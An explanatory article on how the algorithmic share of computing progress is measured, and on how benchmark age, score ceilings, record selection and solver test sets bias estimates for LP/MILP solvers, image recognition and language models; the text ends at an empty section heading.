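# How benchmark age, score ceilings and the choice of long-running records affect measured algorithmic progress

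## What the algorithmic share of progress is and how it is calculated

Computers solve many problems far faster than they did twenty years ago, and some problems that were once out of reach are now routine. Part of this improvement comes from greater computing power, because chips carry out more operations per second and people buy more chips. The rest comes from better algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that programs follow, which let a program reach the same answer with fewer operations. Researchers often divide the total improvement between the two, and the part they credit to algorithms is the algorithmic share. This division helps people judge what would happen if chips stopped getting faster or budgets stopped growing.

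Published estimates of the algorithmic share differ widely. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared old and new programs for two kinds of planning problem. Linear programming (LP) finds the best plan when the goal and all the constraints are linear. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) also requires some quantities to be whole numbers. Computers became about 20 times faster over the two decades. Algorithms added a factor of about nine for LP, which was less than the hardware gain, and about 50 for MILP, which was more.

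Chess is more puzzling, because two studies of it reach very different figures. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, judged that hardware accounted for roughly half of the improvement in chess programs. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in the programs' strength, which left 12% for everything else, including algorithms. Differences between fields may well be real, but a gap this wide within one field suggests that some of the disagreement comes from how progress is measured.

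### Measuring an algorithm in units of computing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems over time. Algorithmic progress is improvement in what a program achieves with a fixed amount of computing power. Researchers can observe it on a benchmark in two ways.

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix the result and see how much computing it needs. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition and found that the computing needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold by 2019. Another way is to fix the computing and see how far the score rises. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show both as shifts in a single curve of performance against spending. When efficiency improves, the curve shifts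 left, so a given performance costs less (the access effect). It also shifts up, so a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Cheaper chips move their curve too, but better algorithms alone would shift it in the same directions.

A gain in score can be converted into a gain in computing efficiency. Suppose that a program's score rises by 10 points every time its computing power grows tenfold, and that a new algorithm scores 15 points more than the old one on the same machine. To gain those 15 points, the old algorithm would need one and a half tenfold increases in computing power, or 10^1.5, which is roughly 30 times as much. The new algorithm is therefore roughly 30 times more efficient.

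The factor of 30 is a compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which computing power would have to grow to match the effect of the better algorithm. The term comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, who wanted a common currency for techniques that improve AI models after their main training. Their recipe has four steps:

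1. Take a model that used training compute C, without the new technique, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model that used the same C with the technique.
3. Estimate the larger amount of compute, C′, that would bring the model without the technique up to that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the technique helps as much as five times more training compute would, the gain is 5.

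Problems tend to start at the third step, because it needs the slope that links compute to score. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write a model's capability as k × ln(F) + b, where F is the training compute, k is the slope and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values are a k of 0.168 and a yearly Δb of 0.297, which give about six times less compute each year, or about 0.3 more capability units each year at fixed compute. The estimated reduction in compute is sensitive to the slope. It was about 4× a year with the slope from one family of models (k = 0.20) and about 20× with the slope from another (k = 0.12). When the slope is shallow, gaining a point through compute alone takes much more compute, so an algorithm that gains the same point is credited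 with a larger saving.

A compute-equivalent gain also depends on the benchmark. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from training a language model on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences between answers. It was above 3,900 on instruction following and above 130 on some other language tasks, but there was no gain on many others.

The gain from an algorithm also depends on how much computing is used, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function of compute instead of a single number. They compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching a lenient error target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a stricter one, which took more computing. A single figure for the transformer's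 gain therefore applies only to a particular error target.

### From two gains to a share

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain from algorithms. If a machine performs ten times as many operations, and better algorithms achieve thirty times as much with each operation, effective compute is 300 times what it was.

Factors that multiply have logarithms that add, so logarithms give a natural way to divide the total. With A for the algorithmic gain and C for the growth in computing over the same period,

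share = ln(A) / (ln(A) + ln(C)).

For A = 30 and C = 10, this is 3.40 / (3.40 + 2.30), or 60%. The scores in the invented case also give 60%, because the algorithm added 15 of the 25 points and the tenfold growth in computing added the other 10. The two calculations agree only while every tenfold step adds the same number of points.

Now suppose that machines became ten times faster and users also bought a hundred times as many of them. If C means the speed of a machine, it is still 10 and the algorithmic share is still 60%. If C means total computing bought, it is 1,000, and the share drops to 3.40 / (3.40 + 6.91), or 33%, even though the algorithm is the same. Both are legitimate answers to different questions, but researchers who publish a percentage do not always state which C they used.

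The algorithmic share depends heavily on which measure of computing growth is used. Hernandez and Brown combined a 25-fold algorithmic gain in image recognition between 2012 and 2018 with a 300,000-fold growth in the computing used for the largest AI training runs, which gives an algorithmic share of 20%. If they had instead used Moore's law, under which chip density doubles about every two years, the share would have been about 61%.

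A deeper objection to any such split is that A and C may not be separable. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then part of its gain exists only because more computing was used. The formula counts that joint part as algorithmic when A comes from a large-scale comparison, and leaves it out when A comes from a small one. A share is still usable as bookkeeping, but it can't be used to tell what would have happened if either algorithms or computing had stayed the same.

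### The rate and the share

The rate of algorithmic progress is how fast A grows. A common way to express it is the doubling time, the time in which algorithms halve the computing power needed for a fixed result. The share also depends on how fast computing grew. If algorithms have a doubling time T_A and computing power doubles every T_C, the formula reduces to

share = T_C / (T_A + T_C).

So the share can fall while algorithms improve as fast as ever, simply because computing speeds up.

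For language models, both algorithmic efficiency and training compute have grown very fast. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months. At that pace, the algorithmic gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000×, while the computing used for training grew about a million-fold. The table compares these figures with the solver figures from Koch and colleagues. The shares, and the doubling times for solvers, are calculated from the published factors.

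| Problem | Algorithmic gain (A) | Growth in computing (C) | Doubling time of algorithms | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP, 2001–2020 | 9× | 20× | about 6 years | 42% |
| MILP, 2001–2020 | 50× | 20× | about 3.4 years | 57% |
| Language models, 2014–2023 | 22,000× | 1,000,000× | about 8 months | 42% |

Fields with the same algorithmic share can have very different rates of algorithmic progress. The share is 42% for both language models and LP, but algorithms for language models improved about nine times as fast. MILP has the highest share of the three, though its algorithms improved far more slowly than those for language models.

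The rows are also not quite comparable. The factor of 20 for solvers reflects faster computers, whereas the million-fold growth for language models also includes much higher spending. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of computing per dollar about every two years for machine-learning chips. If T_C were 24 months, the share for language models would be 24 / (8 + 24), or 75%.

The 22,000× figure is also uncertain because it extrapolates a fitted trend, and no comparison in Ho and colleagues' data directly shows a gain that large. Their preferred estimate of the doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If training compute doubles every six months, the algorithmic share could be anywhere from 30% to 57% based on that interval alone.

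*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) expresses the same relation in growth rates. The growth of a result equals its sensitivity to computing multiplied by the sum of the growth rates of computing and algorithms. Algorithmic growth is therefore the growth of the result divided by the sensitivity, minus the growth of computing. The result here is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI models complete half the time. The estimate of algorithmic growth is about 3.5× a year, with an interval from about 2× to 37×. The wide interval is understandable because algorithmic growth is calculated from the other terms, so any error in them carries into the estimate.

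Some published percentages, such as the 88% for chess, are not log shares. Thompson and colleagues fitted a line relating the strength of chess programs to the computing power they used, and 88% is the share of the variation in strength that the line explains. If algorithms and computing power had both improved at a perfectly steady pace and each had supplied half of the gain, computing power alone would still explain 100% of the variation, because programs with more computing power would always have better algorithms too. The remaining 12% covers only improvement that did not move in step with computing power. It can be far below the algorithmic share, so it does not contradict Grace's estimate that this share is about half.

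Ho and colleagues also report a second kind of percentage for language models, using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much each factor adds when the factors are combined in different orders. This method attributes 5 to 40% of the improvement in performance to algorithms, compared with 42% from the logarithms.

### Grace's survey of six domains

Much of the later discussion goes back to Katja Grace's 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Grace wanted to know how algorithms typically improve, as a guide to how AI might improve once better algorithms could make it more intelligent. The report covered six domains: Boolean satisfiability (SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning.

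Grace compiled competition results, rating lists and published accounts of speed-ups, but ran no programs, and described the report as "a collection of first glances". Where old and new programs had run on different machines, Grace subtracted the approximate contribution of hardware from overall progress. Where nobody had recorded the hardware, Grace often assumed that the programs ran on the best machines of the day and used the known rate at which those machines improved. Grace found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which puts the algorithmic share of total progress between roughly one third (0.5/1.5) and one half (1/2).

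That range is a rounded judgement covering very different fields. Chess, Go and the physics simulations each came out at about half. Grace could not tell how much of the progress in factoring was due to hardware. MILP algorithms roughly doubled in speed every year, which is an algorithmic share of 67%, assuming hardware speed doubles every two years. SAT solvers needed about 10% less time each year, which is a share of about 23% under the same assumption. Hernandez and Brown, who used the survey as a point of comparison, said that most of its estimates took a lot of judgement.

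Grace also observed that the choice of scale can determine whether progress appears to speed up or slow down. Progress that slows on one scale will always accelerate on some other. For example, as chess programs get faster, how many positions they examine, how many moves they look ahead and how well they play all increase, but along differently shaped curves.

### How a benchmark can change the answer

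The formula's input A is measured on a particular benchmark over a particular period. The benchmark's age can affect A because the first years of work on a new task may bring large, easy gains that later years cannot repeat. A score ceiling, the highest score that anyone can reach, can hide progress because a system close to it may improve a great deal while its score hardly changes. The choice of records can also bias the measurement if, as Grace warned, the problems that attract attention are often those on which progress was unusually fast.

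## Why new AI benchmarks can show fast algorithmic gains at first

Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic progress on four AI tasks, and progress looked fastest on the task with the shortest record. Their longest record comes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network whose success in 2012 set off a wave of interest in such networks. In their own run, AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images. They trained publicly available versions of most of the later networks on the same images and noted when each one matched that figure.

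The computing needed for training is the number of operations per image multiplied by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through the set. AlexNet took 90 passes. EfficientNet, a 2019 network, took four and used about half as many operations per image, so its total was 44 times smaller.

For translation, Go and the team video game Dota 2, Hernandez and Brown compared pairs of systems, using published or estimated training costs.

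| Task and level to match | Gain | Length of record | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 44× | 7 years | 16 months |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (2015) | 10× | 4 years | 17 months |
| Translation, Seq2Seq (2014) | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation, GNMT (2016) | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five (2019) | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

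The table suggests that algorithms improve quickly while a task is new and slow down later, but it can't establish this because the length of the record, the field and the number of research groups all vary together. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota results came mostly from single research groups over short periods, so those rates aren't directly comparable with the rates for image recognition and translation.

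The two translation rows cover the same field, and they suggest that the earliest gains were not the fastest. Both records end with the transformer in 2017. The one that starts in 2014 gives a doubling time of six months, while the one that covers only the last year gives four months. If the earliest work had brought the fastest gains, the longer record should have had the shorter doubling time. The one-year record probably shows faster progress because the transformer was one large improvement, and that record attributes all of it to a single year. The two rows match different levels of translation quality, though, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

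Fast gains over a short record can also be followed by slow progress. Suppose that after the eightfold gain in the first year, efficiency on Go had risen only threefold over the next five years, a doubling time of 38 months. The gain over all six years would be 24-fold, or a doubling every 16 months, the same rate as on ImageNet.

### What could make early gains large

The most familiar explanation is that researchers find the easy improvements first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from language models: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. These discoveries can't be repeated, so the next improvement takes more research effort. If this happens on a new benchmark, the slowdown is real, and extrapolating the early rate will overestimate future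 progress.

Researchers who start on a new task can also use methods that already work elsewhere. Hernandez and Brown credit most of the ImageNet gain to a handful of techniques, such as batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, and residual connections, which let signals skip some layers. Batch normalisation alone let researchers match one earlier network with 14 times less computing. Few of these techniques are specific to photographs. Researchers could have applied all of them to a benchmark created in 2020 within its first year, although the field had taken years to develop them. The gain on the new benchmark would be real, but it would mostly reflect progress already included in ImageNet's record. Borrowed methods may also help explain why systems now reach human level on benchmarks sooner than they used to. Systems took 15 years to do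 so on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and seven years on ImageNet, but only nine months on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

The first system is sometimes a poor baseline for measuring progress. OpenAI Five originally trained for ten months while the game's rules changed about every two weeks. The later run started from scratch on the final version of the game. Some of its fivefold reduction in training compute came from not having to adapt to those changes, but Hernandez and Brown could not tell how much.

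Finally, people may choose a short window because something happened in it. They are likely to compare a new system that needs far less computing with its predecessor, but they rarely publish a doubling time for a year without improvement. Ho and colleagues, who placed many AI benchmarks on a single scale, give an extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month for a year would compound to 5^12, or a reduction in compute of about 244 million times. The risk of overstating progress is greatest where a few large steps account for most of it, as they seem to in language models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of their extrapolated gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grew with computing power.

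Researchers can check for some of these causes. Tuning the old system properly would shrink a gain that came from a poorly tuned baseline, and measuring over a longer period would shrink one that came from choosing dates that happened to capture fast progress. If the easy improvements came first, progress would still slow after both corrections.

### Records become rarer even if ideas do not get harder to find

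Chance alone can also make the best result on a new benchmark improve quickly at first. Suppose the results of successive attempts are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. Each of the first n attempts is then equally likely to be the best, so the probability that attempt n sets a record is 1/n.

The expected number of records in the first N attempts is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

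On average, the first 10 attempts set about 2.9 records, including the first attempt, which always sets one. Attempts 91 to 100 set only about 0.1, or about 28 times fewer for the same amount of work.

For large N, the sum is close to ln(N) + 0.58, so each doubling of the number of attempts adds about 0.7 records. Records can keep coming at a steady pace only if the number of attempts grows exponentially.

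A doubling time also depends on how much each record improves on the last one. Suppose that researchers make one attempt a month, and that the efficiency of each attempt, counted in doublings above some baseline, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one doubling. Each new record then beats the old one by one doubling on average, however late it comes. Between the first attempt and the tenth, the best result improves by 1.9 doublings in nine months, a doubling time of 4.7 months. Between the tenth and the hundredth, it improves by 2.3 doublings in 90 months, a doubling time of 40 months. This slowdown is larger than the difference between Go and ImageNet in Hernandez and Brown's table, and it comes entirely from the number of attempts already made. If efficiency had an upper limit, later records would also improve on earlier ones by less, and the slowdown would be sharper.

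This slowdown looks the same as one caused by ideas getting harder to find. In Tadepalli's model, with a fixed amount of research, the growth rate of AI technology is proportional to A^(−β), where A is the level of technology and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find. In the example with monthly attempts, the best efficiency rises roughly as n^0.69, so its growth rate falls as A^(−1.44). This matches Tadepalli's formula with a β of 1.44, even though the quality of the attempts never changed. Researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from a graph of the best results over time. They would also need data on the unsuccessful attempts, to see whether a typical attempt had become worse relative to the same fixed baseline.

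Real attempts are not independent, because people build on the best system so far. If every attempt started from the current record and had the same chance of improving on it, records would arrive at a constant rate. The calculation that assumes independence is still a useful comparison, because a slowdown no steeper than the calculated one is weak evidence that good ideas are running out.

### Early and later years on ImageNet

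ImageNet is the only benchmark in Hernandez and Brown's data with enough successive record-holders to compare its early years with its later ones.

| Network | Year | Efficiency relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 44× |

From 2012 to 2014, efficiency rose 4.3-fold, or 2.1 doublings in two years, which gives a doubling time of 11 months. From 2014 to 2019, it rose 10.2-fold (44/4.3), or 3.4 doublings in five years, for a doubling time of 18 months. Progress was faster at the start, but the difference is much smaller than the one between Go and ImageNet. These doubling times are rough because the intervals are counted in whole years. If the first interval was 30 months, its doubling time would be 14 months.

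Much of the remaining difference may come from how long AlexNet trained. Hernandez and Brown count all 90 of its passes through the images, but it had reached 78.8% accuracy, almost its final level, after 62. Counting only those 62 passes would reduce their total gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. This correction affects only the first interval, because the comparison between GoogLeNet and EfficientNet does not involve AlexNet. The gain from 2012 to 2014 drops to about threefold, and the doubling time rises to about 15 months, compared with 18 for the later years. Because the dates are rough, that difference is little evidence of a fast start.

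An error of this size at the starting point changes the doubling time more when the record is short. Lowering the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold removes about half a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time for the seven-year record by about 10%. The same correction would lengthen the doubling time for the two-month Dota record by about 30%.

Other training choices affected the result in both directions. For every network except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that reduces the learning rate during training, which often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. But the designers of those networks were aiming for higher accuracy than AlexNet's, so tuning them for AlexNet's level could only have increased the gain.

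Dividing the later years further doesn't show whether progress sped up or slowed down, because the result depends on which of two record-holders from 2017 marks the boundary. With MobileNet, the doubling time fell from 27 months before 2017 to 12 months after it, so progress sped up. With ShuffleNet v1, the doubling time rose from 16 months to 22, so progress slowed down.

The fixed target also misses some of what researchers achieved in the middle years. VGG-11, a network from 2014, needed 38% more computing than AlexNet to match its accuracy, but eventually reached 87%. ResNet-50 needed almost twice as much computing as GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, but finished at 93%. Neither set an efficiency record at AlexNet's level, although both clearly advanced accuracy.

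### A faster estimate from the same benchmark

The size of the algorithmic gain is uncertain even on this one benchmark. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given performance every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. At that rate, the gain from 2012 to 2018 would be 256-fold, instead of the 25-fold that Hernandez and Brown measured. The algorithmic share would rise from 61% to 73% if computing grew at the rate of Moore's law, and from 20% to 31% if it grew as fast as the largest training runs.

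Erdil and Besiroglu did not retrain any networks. They collected published results for more than a hundred image-recognition models and fitted a formula to them:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D).

Here C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Weak computing or scarce data can therefore hold accuracy down, however plentiful the other is. Each term includes a yearly improvement from algorithms. For computing, the fitted version is

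C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute),

with compute measured relative to AlexNet's. One year of better algorithms therefore has the same effect on C as multiplying compute by exp(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. This is a doubling about every eight months, and the average over many resampled versions of the data is about nine.

One reason they give for the gap between their nine-month halving time and Hernandez and Brown's 16 months is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Even an old network can soon reach it with more computing, so better algorithms seem to matter less. They tested this by estimating the halving time at different levels of accuracy, counting only a network's single best guess.

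| Accuracy to reach | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The halving time varies about tenfold, mostly because of the last row. Only the newest networks had reached 88%, so the record at that level is probably very short, and its halving time reflects both the difficulty and the newness of the target. The halving time hardly changes between 60% and 80%, which fits Hernandez and Brown's similar figures for AlexNet and ResNet-50. AlexNet scored about 63% on this measure, and the table still implies a halving time of less than eight months at that level. That is about half of Hernandez and Brown's figure, so the choice of target cannot explain the whole gap.

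The two studies also used different evidence. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that retraining an old network with modern software lets it benefit from later improvements, which makes progress look slower. They also left out networks designed by automated search. Hernandez and Brown's last record-holder, EfficientNet, relied on such a search.

Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to estimate how much of the improvement in accuracy from one network to another, within pairs of networks, came from algorithms. The algorithmic part is much larger for the early pairs.

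| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no growth |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no growth |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI, the research organisation where both of them worked, summarises the overall split as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

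The fitted model assumes the same yearly algorithmic improvement throughout, so the falling percentages do not show that algorithmic progress slowed. The algorithmic share fell because the later networks used much more compute and data. As a rough rule, algorithms contribute more than compute to the term C only when compute grows by less than 2.8 times a year. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because they had few models from the early years, and they caution that they cannot tell from their data whether the pace changed.

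### Gains made before the record begins

Benchmarks may also understate early gains. Hernandez and Brown think that the largest gains often come before a system first manages a task, and a benchmark's record leaves these out. No earlier system had matched AlexNet's accuracy, so the record starts with AlexNet at 1×. The 44-fold gain therefore excludes any computing that AlexNet saved compared with scaling up an older method.

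They use Go as an example, suggesting that DQN, an earlier method that had learned to play Atari video games, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much computing as AlphaGo to reach the same strength. They consider a saving of 100-fold or more plausible for new capabilities in general. Including a 100-fold saving in the ImageNet calculation up to 2018 would raise the algorithmic gain from 25-fold to 2,500-fold. With the largest training runs growing 300,000-fold, the algorithmic share would rise from 20% to 38%.

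These figures are guesses about experiments that nobody ran. They also have no upper limit, because the older method could be as crude as trying every possibility. Some older methods might never reach the target, however much computing they used, which would make the gain infinite and the algorithmic share 100%. Hernandez and Brown accept that such numbers may mean little, and recommend studying the whole curve of performance against computing instead. Their argument still limits claims about a fast start, because a record that begins with the first success can show that progress slowed afterwards, but not that the first years on the benchmark were when progress on the task was fastest. Solver benchmarks avoid part of this difficulty, since a test set can include problems no program has solved yet.

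### Newly reached levels in language models

Recent language models offer another test, because a new record starts at each new level of capability. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through them.

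| Index score | First reached in the data | Yearly fall in compute | Models on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 | 16× | 7 |
| 10 | March 2023 | 70× | 3 |
| 15 | March 2023 | 11× | 6 |
| 20 | March 2023 | 9× | 8 |
| 25 | July 2024 | 210× | 7 |
| 30 | December 2024 | 17× | 5 |
| 35 | January 2025 | 26× | 5 |
| 40 | January 2025 | 16× | 6 |
| 45 | February 2025 | 30,000× | 6 |
| 50 | August 2025 | 2× | 2 |
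| 55 | August 2025 | 11× | 2 |
| 60 | August 2025 | 6× | 2 |

The median fall is 13× a year for levels first reached in March 2023 and 26× for those first reached between July 2024 and February 2025, as expected if progress is fastest on new levels. The three newest levels do not fit this pattern, with a median of 6×, but the line for each connects only two models released less than two months apart.

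The starting points also distort these measurements. GPT-4 is the first model in all four of the oldest records because the data contain few weaker models from before 2023. Its score of 21.5 is far above the lowest levels, so the measured falls in compute at those levels are probably too large. At level 20, where GPT-4 is a fair starting point, the fall is only 9×, which strengthens the contrast with the newer levels. Among these, Grok 3 is the first model at level 45, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that level about a week later with far less estimated compute. Scher notes that this difference does not mean algorithms improved tenfold in a week.

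In the comments, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, were driving the results. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× a year and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that this part of the objection was wrong but still thought the estimates were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Such tuning could speed up early gains on any new test. Scher points out that two years earlier almost nobody was training models to use software tools, a skill that now counts heavily in the index.

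Ho and colleagues did a similar calculation with their own scale and found falls of between 2× and 400× a year. The fastest falls were at middle capability levels, while the two highest levels had falls of only 2×. They considered the method unreliable because so few models were available for each level.

Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, may also make compute requirements fall quickly once a model has reached a new level. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, but it requires someone to train the larger model first.

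Prices show the clearest contrast between old and new performance levels. For several benchmarks, Epoch AI recorded the price per million tokens (words or parts of words) of the cheapest model that could match an earlier model's score. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the price of matching GPT-4 fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to 13 cents in May 2024, then to 12 cents in December 2024. The price of matching the stronger GPT-4o fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to 12 cents in December. Over those seven months, the price of the older level fell by 8% and the price of the newer one by 98%.

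The same model, Phi 4, set the final price in both records. By then the price of the older level was already close to the lowest on the market (no model in these records cost less than 7 cents), so it had little room to fall, however much algorithms improved. Across all the benchmarks, Epoch AI found that prices fell 9× to 900× a year depending on the level, and cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

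Competition probably explains part of the difference as well. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* found that prices fell more slowly, and more evenly across quality levels, among models with open licences, which many companies can offer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running whole benchmarks, which also reflects how many tokens a model uses. For a fixed level of performance, this cost fell by 5× to 10× a year. When they considered only open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed a fall of about 3× a year to algorithms.

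## How test problems and time limits shape the record of linear and integer programming solvers

Solvers are general-purpose programs for linear programming (LP) and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) problems, such as choosing which ships should carry which cargo. Most LP solvers use the simplex method or a barrier method. The simplex method, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947, moves from corner to corner of the region of allowed plans. Barrier methods, which became practical after a breakthrough in 1984, move through the region's interior.

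Whole-number requirements make a problem much harder. A MILP solver first ignores them and solves the resulting LP. If the best plan calls for 3.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into two versions, one with at most three trucks and one with at least four, and solves each the same way. It drops a branch when its LP solution is no better than a whole-number plan the solver already has. This procedure, called branch and bound, ends with a proof that no better plan exists. Much of the progress has come from keeping the number of branches small, for example with cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out some fractional plans but no whole-number ones.

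Running time is a natural way to compare solvers, because they all have to reach the same best value. Researchers can also run an old release and a new one on the same computer, which avoids much of the guesswork about old machines in Grace's survey. But the result can still change a great deal depending on which problems they choose and how long they wait for an answer.

### Old and new solvers on one computer

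In 2022, Koch and colleagues compared the best solvers of about 2001 with the best of 2020. The old group was CPLEX 7 and Xpress 14, with MOSEK 3 for LP only. The new group had recent releases of the same solvers, plus Gurobi and, for LP only, COPT. For each problem they kept the fastest time from each group. This matters because solvers with similar averages can differ by a factor of 1,000 on a single problem.

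Two tests measured the hardware speedup separately. In the first, an unchanged barrier code ran an average of 21 times faster on a modern Core i7 than on an 870 MHz Pentium III across 33 LPs, with speedups on individual problems ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times. In the second, a network simplex code that had barely changed between releases ran about 20 times faster.

Both groups then ran on the Core i7. Within 24 hours, both could solve 56 of the 60 LPs and 105 of the 339 MILPs. Only those problems were used to calculate the ninefold gain for LP and the 50-fold gain for MILP, which give the algorithmic shares of 42% and 57%. Each gain is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n speed-ups, so a few extreme cases do not dominate.

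These shares depend on how busy the computer was. The factor of 20 comes from an otherwise idle machine. When Koch and colleagues kept all the processor's cores busy, the network code ran only about 9.5 times faster than on the Pentium III. Using 9.5 as the hardware speedup would raise the algorithmic share to 49% for LP and 64% for MILP.

Parallel computing has the opposite effect, because any benefit from extra cores counts as algorithmic. The new solvers could use up to eight threads, which let a program do several things at once, but the hardware tests used only one. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch (2016), in *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming*, put the average gain from multithreading at about threefold. If the gain were the same here, counting it as hardware would leave 17× for algorithms and 60× for hardware, and algorithms' share of the MILP speedup would drop from 57%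 to 41%. Neither treatment is clearly right, because old programs gain almost nothing from extra cores until someone redesigns the algorithms.

### From unsolvable to easy

Koch and colleagues describe three stages that a MILP problem goes through. At first no solver can solve it, and it almost always becomes solvable because algorithms improve. Algorithms and hardware then both reduce the running time until the problem counts as easy. After that, any further speed-up comes mostly from hardware.

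They did not calculate a share for each stage, but their data allow a rough one.

| Stage | Problems | Algorithmic gain | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly solvable | 149 that no old solver finished in a day | at least 830× | at least 69% |
| Solvable then and now | 105 that both groups solved | 50× | 57% |
| Already easy | one, nw04, with similar times for both groups | about 1× | about 0% |

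The 149 problems come from the 240 in the benchmark set of MIPLIB 2017, the latest version of the standard MILP library. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average to solve them, while the old ones had not finished after 86,400 seconds, so the gain is at least 830-fold. Koch and colleagues warn against reading that ratio as the actual speed-up, which could be any larger number.

This is the most direct evidence that the algorithmic share changes as problems mature. It is weaker than it looks in the table because the rows group problems by outcome, and a problem is newly solvable partly because algorithms happened to help it a lot. Following the same problems over time would give better evidence.

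Koch, Martin and Pfetsch came close to doing this with SIP, an academic solver that had finished 41 of 59 problems within an hour in 1998. On a computer about 30 times faster, SIP finished only about five more. Newer solvers on the same computer finished about ten more than SIP. Faster hardware mostly shortened runs that already succeeded, as expected from the three stages.

Hardware can matter in the first stage too. One LP with 29 million variables became public in January 2008, when no solver could handle it. Barrier methods needed at least about 256 gigabytes of memory, which few people had. In April 2009 CPLEX solved it in 139 days by keeping part of the data on disk. Modern solvers on an 88-core machine solve it in 16.5 hours, about 200 times faster. Koch and colleagues describe the progress in the first year as infinite, which is one reason to leave that step out of an average.

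The problems in a library become easier to solve over time. When the 2003 version of MIPLIB appeared, 22 of its 60 problems were easy, three were hard and 35 had no known optimal solution. By the end of 2010, 41 were easy, 15 were hard and only four still had no known optimal solution, according to *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010). Curators then dropped problems that had become too easy and added harder ones. Each new version returns the record to an earlier stage, when algorithms contribute more to measured progress. If researchers had kept timing solvers on the 2003 library alone, times on most of its problems would by now reflect little except hardware gains.

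### Which problems count

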